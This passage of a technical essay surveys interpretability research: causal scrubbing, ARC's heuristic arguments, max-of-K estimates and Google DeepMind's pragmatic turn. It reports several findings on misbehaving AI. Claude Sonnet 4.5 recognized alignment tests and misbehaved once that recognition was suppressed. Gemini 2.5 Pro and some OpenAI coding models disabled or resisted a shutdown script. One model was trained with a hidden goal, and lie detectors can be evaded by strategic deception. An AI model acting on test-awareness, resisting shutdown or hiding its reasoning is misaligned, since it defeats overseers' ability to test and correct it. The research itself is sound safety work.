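The critic agreed about the record but thought it was the wrong test, because by that standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops. The critic's preferred test was whether interpretability makes principled, falsifiable predictions about networks. The critic thought it clearly did, and cited rough accounts of how networks copy text and do arithmetic, and evidence for superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions.

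Another commenter replied that people would have predicted superposition without looking inside a network. The critic then pointed to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. These features tend to be easier to interpret than the ones standard statistical methods find, which was not certain in advance. Both sides agreed, however, that written explanations of such features recover a negligible share of a model's performance.

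Hilton and the critic largely agreed in the end. The critic also doubts that easily understood stories will be enough, and expects a successful theory to need a complicated formalism that nobody has yet. The critic endorsed all of Hilton's aims for ARC. Hilton wanted it to avoid becoming attached to formal requirements that it can't connect to an application, and to look for concrete cases that test its intuitions. He also wanted it to pursue applications that don't depend on one form of explanation, and to follow other theories.

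They also agreed that toy networks were useful. ARC had begun to turn interpretability stories about such networks, such as the one about max-of-*K*, into semi-formal heuristic explanations. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about the order of work. The critic wanted to study particular networks first and let a general definition emerge later, if at all.

### A partial retraction

A mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC withdrew a harsher objection in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*. The objection was that ARC wanted a single formal language for logic and statistics even though the two have nothing deep in common. On this view, number theorists can make good guesses by treating primes as random, but that doesn't justify a unified theory of logic and statistics, just as the predictable randomness of cat coloration doesn't justify a unified theory of statistics and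 cats.

The writer changed their mind because of the no-coincidence principle. This is roughly the claim that if a program has a property that would be very surprising if it arose by chance, something in the program's code explains most of the surprise.

Take a Boolean circuit with ten input bits and five output bits that never outputs 00000. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were random, the probability of avoiding 00000 every time would be

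(31/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1 in 130 trillion.

Now suppose somebody notices that the last output bit depends on only three input bits. Those three bits have 2³ = 8 settings, so the chance that the last output bit is 1 for all of them is 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. If it is always 1, the output can never be 00000. The observation makes that property far less surprising but doesn't prove it.

Explaining why some other circuits never output 00000 would require a proof. For instance, part of a circuit might check cases of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and allow the output 00000 only if it finds an exception. One can't fully explain why that circuit never outputs 00000 without knowing whether an exception exists. A complete set of reasons for surprising behavior therefore has to include both logic and statistics. The writer concluded that ARC had found an interesting class of questions.

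The principle almost certainly fails in its most general form, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a program's behavior behind a secret key. The writer therefore wanted ARC to spend less time on these extreme cases and more on experiments with particular systems, but still didn't find its results exciting enough to show that the agenda was productive. This gives people a better reason to study heuristic arguments, but interpretability researchers needn't wait for the outcome of that work.

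### Giving up on faithful explanations

Shlegeris first proposed optimizing causal scrubbing's score but judging the results on practical tasks, much as developers train a language model to predict web text but evaluate it largely by what it can do. He later lost confidence in faithful explanations altogether.

In a later retrospective on causal scrubbing, he still considered it the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation explains. But he thought its main contribution was the negative results that led his team to abandon interpretability. In his view, nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network, and he didn't expect anyone to, so measures of faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations, but he was glad that causal scrubbing had led it to stop.

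He recommended that people who work with a model's internals test their methods on downstream tasks. His examples include measurement tampering detection, which is the problem in ARC's camera example, and weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model has to learn a task well from a weaker supervisor's labels. A method could do well on either task without explaining how the network works.

Shlegeris suspected that few people had adopted causal scrubbing because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. He thought the explanations looked bad because they were unimpressive. A researcher who chooses a stricter test gets worse-looking results, so published scores may make the field look better than it is.

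His pessimism is based on experience with a small number of circuits. It also seems to be about explanations that a person can fully understand, which is how another commenter read him. That commenter had no strong opinion on whether an unlabeled set of components, of the kind ACDC finds, could be good enough for a practical task. If that reading is right, his argument doesn't rule out ARC's explanations, which people don't need to understand.

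ARC's methods still have to be tested in the same way. ARC found that, in small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but did not beat methods that search for inputs that cause those outputs.

### The record on downstream tasks

By the end of 2025, one of the largest interpretability teams had reached a view much like Shlegeris's. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a shift away from complete reverse-engineering, which the team had found disappointing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

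The team now chooses a concrete safety goal and then a "proxy task", a test on current models that should show progress toward that goal. It first tries simple methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's activations). It uses more complicated methods only if these fail.

Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. They had found the best direction by comparing the activations on just two contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

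The direction could also have contained concepts related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it might have caused some of the behavior it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with mixed results. It measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. Lower error was better, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what achieving it would make possible. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on removing selected knowledge from a model were similarly poor. Another group found an advantage in detecting personal information, but not when the data was only in English.

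Sparse autoencoders did better at discovering things nobody was looking for. For example, they revealed that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer or claim ignorance when asked an easy question.

They also helped in an auditing exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. This task is close to what interpretability is for, but it was easier than a real audit would be because the colleagues could search a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents.

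Sometimes the simplest method was enough to explain a model's behavior. Google DeepMind studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solves math problems and sometimes disables a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

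Another project required access to a model's internals. Every example in the training data contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

Hilton's 2024 remark therefore needs some revision. Work with a model's internals has solved a few practical problems that other methods were poorly suited to, but mostly with simple tools and a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind doesn't count the Sonnet experiment as interpretability, because the researchers used the direction mainly to control the model. The team also chose the examples to support its new approach and had supervised several of the projects, so this is not an independent survey.

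*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives more favorable examples, in which a discovery about how networks work helped somebody design a better one. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing an image classifier's outputs to its inputs and used it to find a classifier that set a new standard. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Neither advance required a complete explanation of a network or a formal definition of explanation. A comparison between interpretability tools and baselines on a fixed task could easily miss such benefits.

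The choice of components might explain some of the disappointing results. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier circuits were unsuitable for many downstream applications because they consisted of attention heads and neurons, which are hard to interpret. They build circuits from interpretable features instead. But Google DeepMind's results suggest that interpretable features don't automatically help, at least with classification.

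Researchers also haven't agreed on how to compare methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark with four tasks and five models. It rewards methods that identify the relevant causal pathways in a network precisely and concisely. Its scores can show which method is best at finding a mechanism, but not whether finding it helps with a practical problem.

### The case for full understanding

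A few days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not his team. He compares experiments on a model's behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the results can be misleading. With a proper debugger, programmers often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when behavior can't distinguish two hypotheses, for example about whether a model is scheming.

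He also expects it to stay useful longer. Someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail on a new kind of model.

Gao thinks ambitious interpretability already has good ways to measure progress, including causal scrubbing. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. Shlegeris stopped because of low scores, but Gao sees them as room for improvement. He agrees that researchers have little incentive to publish a result that passes a stricter test but looks no more impressive than earlier work, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigor.

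Gao cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels as evidence of progress. A 2022 account of a behavior of roughly similar complexity needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret.

Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but would judge it by practical results, like other interpretability work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods carry extra burdens but must compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

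This problem is less serious if the task itself tests understanding. For example, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" claims that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. Researchers can test many smaller claims in this way without first agreeing on what a full explanation is.

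A proxy task can still mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, because it only recognizes explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Training a model against the detector is also risky, because it can favor models that hide the signal. A reader of Gao's post thought this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be, and that a full understanding might be harder to evade.

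The two camps also disagree about how much researchers should plan. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that asking researchers to do this steers them away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but suspects too many already do.

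The Sonnet experiment doesn't clearly belong to either side. It began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward treating its situation as real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, finds practical tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research.

Theory could also help without starting from a definition of explanation. Gao presents singular learning theory and computational mechanics as promising directions, not established results. Singular learning theory studies the mathematics of learning and might explain why trained models generalize. Computational mechanics might explain how a model arranges its beliefs geometrically. The mathematician who withdrew the objection to ARC works on applying renormalization to networks. All three approaches start from how networks learn or from their statistical structure.

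Gao has no watertight definition of "full understanding", and one reader asked what the term could mean. No person can hold every detail of a large network in mind. Given enough time, someone might be able to answer any one question about it, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The reader considered this unattainable.

The reader had once hoped that good heuristic arguments could at least make such answers much more reliable than pragmatic methods. Two findings about real networks had made them less optimistic. When researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, and some attention heads work against the behavior the rest of the network produces. Such a head resembles the "anti-early curve detector", and a heuristic argument would also miss it until somebody pointed it out.

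## Can an interpretability finding be turned into a heuristic argument?

Causal scrubbing already has most of the parts of a heuristic estimator, so it is the natural place to try the conversion. The quantity to estimate is the average of the measured behavior, E[*f*(*x*)]. The argument is the researcher's hypothesis about which components carry which information, and the best guess is the scrubbed expectation:

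G(E[*f*(*x*)] | hypothesis) = scrubbed expectation.

The presumption of independence comes in through the swaps, which break any relation between activations that the hypothesis doesn't mention.

### A product of two signs

Let *x* be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two components, *a* and *b*, each copy *x*, and the behavior is the product *ab*. Since *a* and *b* always agree, the product is always 1, and so is its mean.

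Suppose a researcher claims that *a* carries the sign of *x* and that *b* is unimportant. On each run, the algorithm takes *a* from an input with the right sign and *b* from a random input. The two agree half the time, so the estimate is

½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

If the researcher claims that both components carry the sign of *x*, the algorithm takes both from inputs with the right sign, and the estimate rises to 1. In the earlier example of *z*², a covariance made the same correction from 0 to 1. Here the algorithm makes it without calculating a covariance, by keeping the two signs matched and averaging the outputs.

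The result also depends on Redwood Research's convention that unimportant inputs to the same node share one random input. If the researcher calls both *a* and *b* unimportant, *a* and *b* still agree because they share a random input, so the estimate is 1. Adding the true claim that *a* carries the sign of *x* then lowers the estimate to 0.

One researcher has tentatively proposed a variant that is closer to ARC's idea. By default, every path from the input to the output gets its own random input, so the estimate for *ab* starts at 0. An argument consists of sorting the paths into groups that share an input, and one group may receive the actual input. Putting *a* and *b* in the same group raises the estimate to 1 without any claim about what they carry.

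This variant also puts a price on the hypothesis, which Redwood had considered but not worked out. Suppose there are *T* paths and |*D*| inputs in the dataset, and the argument leaves *k* groups for the algorithm to draw freely. The surprise of the argument is

(*T* − *k*) × log₂|*D*| bits.

With three paths and 1,024 inputs, an empty argument takes 0 bits, tying two of the paths together takes 10, and fixing all three to the actual input takes 30. So the hypothesis that everything matters, which gets a perfect score in ordinary causal scrubbing, now takes the most bits. But the number of bits also depends on the size of the dataset. With 2,048 inputs the last two figures would be 11 and 33, although the claims about the network are the same. The person who proposed this method also doubts that it is the right way to measure surprise.

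### Noise that looks smaller than it is

Ignoring a relation made the network look worse than it is in the product of two signs, but ignoring a harmful relation makes the network look better than it is.

Redwood analyzes a toy model in which a single neuron represents two variables at once. Here is a version with simple numbers. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The right answer is *x*₁² + *x*₂², and the neuron outputs

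(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂.

The last term is interference between the two variables. It is the neuron's only error, and the average squared error is E[(2*x*₁*x*₂)²] = 4.

Redwood's strategy is to separate the clean terms from the interference and claim that only the clean terms explain the performance. The algorithm then takes the interference from another random input. The error no longer falls on the inputs where it actually occurs, but its average size is the same, so the estimated loss is still 4. This successfully converts the finding that the neuron represents two variables into an argument about two clean terms, with the rest treated as noise. If another part of the network compensated for the interference, the hypothesis would have to include that too.

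Now write the interference as *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂. The network's output hasn't changed, but there are now two identical noise terms, each with variance 1. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, so the true contribution to the loss is

1 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

If the algorithm resamples the two terms separately, it drops their covariance and estimates 1 + 1 = 2. Splitting the interference into 100 equal terms would lower the estimate to 0.04. A researcher could make the estimated noise almost vanish by rewriting the graph, without learning anything about the network.

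An estimate that is too low by 2 can hide an omission. Suppose the network also has a helpful component, and scrubbing it raises the loss by 2. A hypothesis that omits this component and splits the noise in two gets a scrubbed loss of 2 + 2 = 4, which equals the network's real loss. Redwood's convention prevents this when both noise terms feed the same node, because they then share a random input, but not when they reach the output through different nodes.

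This is an example of cherry-picking, which Christiano and colleagues expect to succeed against any estimator that weighs whatever arguments it receives. They still want every sound informal argument to have a formal version that keeps the estimate near the right value, even when someone adds further arguments chosen to mislead.

Causal scrubbing meets this demand in the small examples above, because a joint hypothesis permits only the swaps that both of the original hypotheses permit. Once somebody has claimed that *a* and *b* both carry the sign of *x*, no later hypothesis can restore the swaps that separate them, so the estimate stays at 1. Likewise, once somebody has tied the two noise terms together, the estimate stays at 4. This protection depends on somebody finding the right claim and on everyone using the same graph.

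The same thing can happen in real circuits when they contain components that suppress a behavior. Redwood Research gives the example of heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit that work against the correct name. Suppose two helpful components each add 1 to the score of the right answer and a suppressing component subtracts 1, for a total of 1, and that scrubbing any of them reduces its average contribution to 0. A hypothesis that includes only one helpful component also predicts 1. It is as accurate as the full account and simpler, so a search for the lowest total surprise would choose it.

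Redwood's adversary could point out the missing components, but ARC has reportedly found that such an exchange doesn't always converge on an answer. Another suggestion is to leave out the suppressing components on purpose and explain how well the network would do without them. A hypothesis would then need both helpful components to match the total of 2. This reasoning depends on the components' effects simply adding up, which they often don't.

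### Claims that put information in

A scrubbing hypothesis can also be false and still raise the estimate. In an example from Redwood, a network receives a number and is asked to guess the last bit of its hash, which looks random to anyone who can't compute the hash function. Half the inputs are marked EASY and half HARD. On an EASY input, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1. On a HARD input, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20. The network can instead answer "I don't know" on any input, which scores 0.

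A network that can't compute hashes does best by guessing on EASY inputs and declining to answer on HARD ones. It averages 0.5 on the first kind and 0 on the second, or 0.25 overall.

Suppose a researcher claims that the network makes its usual guess on EASY inputs but gives the correct answer on HARD ones. To scrub a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, the algorithm picks another input on which, under the hypothesis, the network outputs 1. Half the time this is another HARD input, and the network says "I don't know". The other half of the time it is an EASY input on which the network happens to guess 1, and 1 is the right answer to the original question. The average score on HARD inputs rises from 0 to 5. On EASY inputs it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the guesses turn into "I don't know". The estimate for all inputs is

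(5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625,

which is more than ten times the true score. The network never computed a hash. The algorithm needed the correct answers to decide which swaps to permit, and the choice of swaps passed them on to the network.

This trick doesn't work on sparse covariance propagation, because the estimator calculates each listed covariance from the definition of the system. The list can be badly chosen, but it can't contain a false claim about the network. A scrubbing hypothesis does make such claims, and the algorithm tests them only by checking whether the average comes out right.

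The underlying difference is between deduction and induction. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) calls an estimate deductive if it infers a system's behavior from the structure of its definition, and inductive if it generalizes from observed cases. His definitions are informal, but causal scrubbing is clearly inductive because it produces its estimate by running parts of the network on sampled inputs and averaging the results, even though the hypothesis it tests is about the network's mechanism.

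### Modeling the activations

ARC's activation modeling approach can be deductive. It describes the activations at each layer with a probability distribution. The simplest version uses normal distributions. It starts from the mean and covariances of the inputs, approximates how the next layer transforms them, fits another normal distribution to the result, and continues to the output. This is covariance propagation applied to a neural network, and the argument is again a list of the covariances to keep.

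Interpretability can suggest which variables a heuristic argument should use. Suppose two neurons compute *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*, where *s* and *t* are independent features with variances 4 and 1. The neurons have a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3, which has to be included in an argument about neurons, whereas an argument about *s* and *t* can leave their covariance at 0. If a sparse autoencoder finds features that are more independent than neurons, the presumption of independence will be more accurate for them and there will be fewer exceptions to list. However, the autoencoder's own parameters count as part of the explanation, so using it is worthwhile only if it removes more from the list of exceptions than its parameters add to the explanation.

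Going layer by layer can fail because the distribution at one layer may leave out information that matters at a later one. In an example from ARC, the first layer receives *x* and passes on both *x* and *h*(*x*), where *h* is a function that returns a random-looking bit. The second layer computes *h*(*x*) again and outputs 1 if the two bits match. They always match, so the output is always 1. But a simple distribution can't represent the relation between *x* and *h*(*x*), so the bit is modeled as a coin flip and the estimated output is 0.5.

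Causal scrubbing has no difficulty here. Under the hypothesis that both copies of *h* depend on the same input, it runs *h* twice on that input and gives an estimate of 1, without requiring any knowledge of what *h* computes. Sampling preserves relations even when nobody understands them, so it is more accurate than activation modeling in this case but less informative about what an explanation has to contain.

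To fix this, ARC suggests modeling all the layers jointly, so that a relation in one layer can carry over to the next. The researcher who proposed the path-grouping variant could not see how to build such a model by calculation alone. One can instead fit distributions to activations recorded on sample inputs, but that reintroduces induction. And if one fits each layer separately, the middle layers no longer affect the estimate of the output.

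The methods also differ in how much computation they take. For a network with *n* layers, the purely calculated model takes roughly *n* steps, and a model fitted to *N* samples takes about *n* × *N*. Causal scrubbing multiplies this by the number of paths, which can grow exponentially with depth.

### An estimate for one input

The estimates so far have been averages, but catching tampering in the camera example requires checking whether an explanation found on trusted data also accounts for the network's behavior on one new input. An estimator that only handles averages can't do this check, which is called mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview lists it as an optional ingredient of the center's plan.

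Causal scrubbing extends to single inputs without any new theory. One runs the important paths on the new input, draws everything else from trusted data, and averages over several draws. Suppose a network outputs *ab* + *c*. On trusted data *a* and *b* both copy the sign of *x*, and *c* is always 0, so the output is always 1. On a new, positive input, *a* is 1 but *b* is −1, and *c* is 2. The output is −1 + 2 = 1, as usual. An explanation that attributes the output to *a* and *b* keeps their actual values and takes *c* from trusted data, which gives

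1 × (−1) + 0 = −1.

The estimate disagrees with the output, so a program can raise an alarm.

The wording of the hypothesis affects whether the algorithm detects the anomaly. Suppose the researcher has claimed that *a* and *b* carry the sign of *x*, and the algorithm makes every swap this claim permits. The new input is positive, so the algorithm takes both activations from trusted positive inputs. The estimate is then 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, which raises no alarm. Although the claim is true of all the trusted data, the algorithm misses the anomaly because the claim let it replace *b*'s actual value on the new input with the value *b* was supposed to have.

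Leaving a suppressing component out of an explanation can also hide an anomaly. In the network with two helpful components and one suppressing component, some unfamiliar component might replace the second helpful one on a new input, leaving the total at 1. An explanation that includes all three original components predicts 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the mismatch reveals the anomaly. The smaller explanation, with only one helpful component, predicts 1 and misses it.

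Covariance propagation needs a new rule for single inputs, because one input has no covariance. For a product, one can write each factor as its mean plus a deviation, *a* = μₐ + δₐ and *b* = μ_b + δ_b, so that

*ab* = μₐμ_b + μₐδ_b + μ_bδₐ + δₐδ_b.

If the argument mentions the pair, the estimate keeps all four terms. Otherwise it drops the last one. Averaged over inputs, the estimate is μₐμ_b plus the covariance with the last term and μₐμ_b alone without it, so the estimates for single inputs agree with the earlier estimate of the mean. For two components that copy the sign of *x*, the estimate for every input is 1 with the argument and 0 without it. The general method is called Wick propagation, but the researcher who sketched it for neural networks was unsure of the details.

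A simpler option with activation models is to flag any input whose activations are improbable under the fitted distribution, which is a standard method of anomaly detection. This also flags inputs that are unusual in ways the output doesn't depend on, whereas ARC wants to know whether the output has its usual cause.

The same researcher suggested training a max-of-*K* network to output the smallest number instead of the largest whenever a rare trigger appears, explaining its behavior on ordinary sequences, and then checking whether the explanation flags the input as anomalous when the trigger appears.

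### Estimating the accuracy of a max-of-*K* network

Max-of-*K* is also the task on which researchers have turned an interpretability finding into a heuristic argument and calculated a number from the weights. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) on scaling compact proofs list heuristic arguments as one of three ways to deal with noise, along with fine-tuning the network and sampling. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried heuristic arguments on a network with the same design as the one Gross and colleagues studied.

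Wu's network reads ten numbers from 1 to 64, all different, and outputs a probability for each possible answer. He estimates its soft accuracy, which is the average probability it gives to the correct answer. The estimate comes from tables that he computes by multiplying the network's weight matrices, and the calculation has four stages:

1. Fix the largest number, *v*, and the number in the last position. Look up how strongly the last position attends to *v*, and work out the distribution of its attention scores for the smaller numbers. This stage is exact except for rounding.
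2. Turn the scores into shares of attention. The largest number's share is *X*/(*X* + *Y*₁ + … + *Y*₉), where *X* is the exponential of its score and the *Y*s are the exponentials of the others. Wu treats all ten as independent. He then averages over the possible last numbers.
3. For each possible answer, add up the contributions from the largest number, the smaller numbers, the direct path and position. For each smaller number, multiply its share of attention by its effect on the answer, treating the two as independent.
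4. Turn the totals into a probability for *v*, then average over all values of *v*.

Carrying exact distributions through these stages would be too slow, so Wu divides each distribution into ten equally likely bins and keeps only the mean of each bin. To add two quantities, he adds every pair of bin means, sorts the 100 results and groups them into ten new bins. For example, with two bins, adding a quantity with bin means 0 and 2 to an independent copy gives 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are grouped into bins with means 1 and 3. If the two quantities were always equal, the correct means would be 0 and 4, so presuming independence would make the sum look less variable than it is, as with the duplicated noise.

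According to ARC, the explanation very roughly mirrors the cubic proof. Both treat the largest number, the last number and the remaining numbers separately, and both take time that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For the remaining numbers, Wu uses the distribution of smaller numbers and positions that actually occurs, whereas the proof assumes the worst distracting number and order. He also estimates the typical size of the errors from position and imperfect copying instead of bounding them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

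For a network that had trained for a long time, the true soft accuracy was 0.99990 and the estimate was 0.99992. The difference of 0.002 percentage points is less impressive than it looks, because a guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.01 points. The estimated probability given to wrong answers was 0.00008, about a fifth below the true value of 0.00010.

A harder test used 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight, which made their accuracies vary. The estimates tracked the true accuracies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu called himself "somewhat satisfied". He was not very worried that he had tuned the method to fit, because it has few adjustable parts and he hadn't used its accuracy to decide how to change it.

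Using more bins consistently lowered the estimate, so coarse rounding probably accounts for some of the excess. The third stage may account for more of it. A number just below the largest gets more attention than smaller numbers, and it also pushes the output toward itself. Treating these two effects as unrelated understates that number's influence in the sequences where the network is likely to be wrong. Wu doesn't say how much each approximation contributes.

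ARC says the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the provable bounds are. A talk on *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* gives one network's accuracy as 99.73% by brute force, with lower bounds of 98.4% from a cubic proof and about 55% from a sub-cubic proof. The cubic bound is thus 1.33 points below the true accuracy, while Wu's estimate for his trained network was off by 0.002. But the talk's network takes four numbers as input, possibly with repeats, and its accuracy counts right answers instead of averaging probabilities. The gap is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it, though the figures don't show how large the heuristic estimate's advantage is. The estimates for the noisy copies were also too high, which is dangerous for a safety claim. A valid lower bound may be too low to be useful, but it can't exceed the true accuracy.

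Wu left two problems open. He strongly suspected that his argument would exceed the limit set by surprise accounting, which is roughly the number of parameters in the network, about 8,500 here. He also had no version of the estimate for a single input, so it can't yet be used for anomaly detection.

### From label to formula

The usual description of a max-of-*K* network is that it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Wu's calculation uses neither part of this description. The program reads the attention scores from a table, whatever their values. If the network attended to small numbers instead, the program would run in the same way and report a low accuracy.

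The interpretation still helped determine which numbers to treat separately and which relations to ignore. But Wu found it confusing to distinguish the argument from the estimator in this setting, so he treated them as one object. ARC wants a program to search for arguments, but here a person built the insight into the estimator, and it isn't clear what a program would have had to search for.

Causal scrubbing keeps more of the label, but only as a rule for sorting inputs. "Greater than 3" is easy to turn into such a rule, but "sarcastic remarks" is harder because it requires a program to decide which texts in the dataset are sarcastic. If that program is a language model, the formal hypothesis contains another network that nobody has explained.

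Dropping the label and keeping only the formula avoids this. Wu's thesis presents deductive estimation as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability because it doesn't require anyone to understand any part of the model. But such a formula covers only the quantity and the inputs it was written for. Wu's estimate applies only to sequences with no repeats, which make up less than half of all random sequences of ten numbers from 1 to 64.

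Someone who knows the verbal account can reason about the others immediately. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* gives the example of a long run of 62s followed by a single 63. The network attends more to the 63 than to any one 62, but the 62s together can outweigh it. In the four-number networks, the 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 62. At that ratio, nine 62s would leave the 63 with only 3.4/(3.4 + 9), or about 27%, of the attention, and the network would probably answer 62. To predict this error with Wu's method, somebody would first have to rewrite the calculation for sequences with repeats.

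## Can reasoning from the weights match running the network?

Gabriel Wu's estimate for a trained max-of-*K* network was off by only 0.002 percentage points, but this doesn't show whether the calculation was worth doing, because he could also have run the network on random sequences and averaged the results. Since 2025, ARC has used this kind of sampling as the standard for mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of a network's average behavior computed from its weights instead of by running it. ARC wants them to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

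### Sampling as a standard

If one runs a network on *N* random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is

Var(output) / *N*.

The computation grows in proportion to *N*, so halving the typical error takes four times as much computation. We can therefore work out how accurate sampling would be for any amount of computation, give another method the same amount, and compare the errors. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation is convincing. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough.

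Sampling ignores a network's structure, so it works on any network but can't use that structure to reduce the number of runs. Suppose a program labels a model's output catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to detect one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

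ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, a term it still can't define. Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a simple heuristic argument estimates its average output as 0. Someone then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampling estimate would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because no argument connects those 100 inputs to the million or so others. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator may return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

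The rule allows an estimator to check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative. The rule also applies inside the network, so an estimator can't conclude that two neurons are correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples. Most interpretability experiments, including causal scrubbing, break this rule.

A mechanistic estimate can meet the standard without making the network understandable to people, and ARC accepts this. The standard also assumes that the quantity to be estimated has already been specified. For safety, that quantity might be the probability of a catastrophic output, so someone still has to supply a program that recognizes catastrophes, and a capable model might fool that program.

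Real inputs cause another difficulty, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Michael Winer says that it is fine to learn about the world from samples, as long as one understands the model mechanistically. He argues that training has optimized the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world this way. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output from the fitted curve. This should be more accurate than running the same samples through the network. ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

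### The matching sampling principle

Eric Neyman and five colleagues at ARC stated the underlying conjecture in 2025 and called it the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be a network architecture and θ its parameters. The network takes a context *c*, which specifies the question, and a random input *x*. The conjecture says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

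- G takes at most a constant factor more time than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of 1/ε² samples: E_*c*[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].
- G is mechanistic.

The context keeps the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question. The explanation has to be ready before the question is drawn, and there can be far too many questions for a table of answers to fit in it.

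This version requires only that an explanation exist. A stronger "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random seed, takes at most a constant factor more time than training, and produces π. The error is then an average over random seeds as well as contexts. The explaining algorithm can follow all of training and build the explanation as the network learns.

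In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match or exceed *any* estimation procedure, provided the method receives the training trajectory or selection process that produced any parameters involved.

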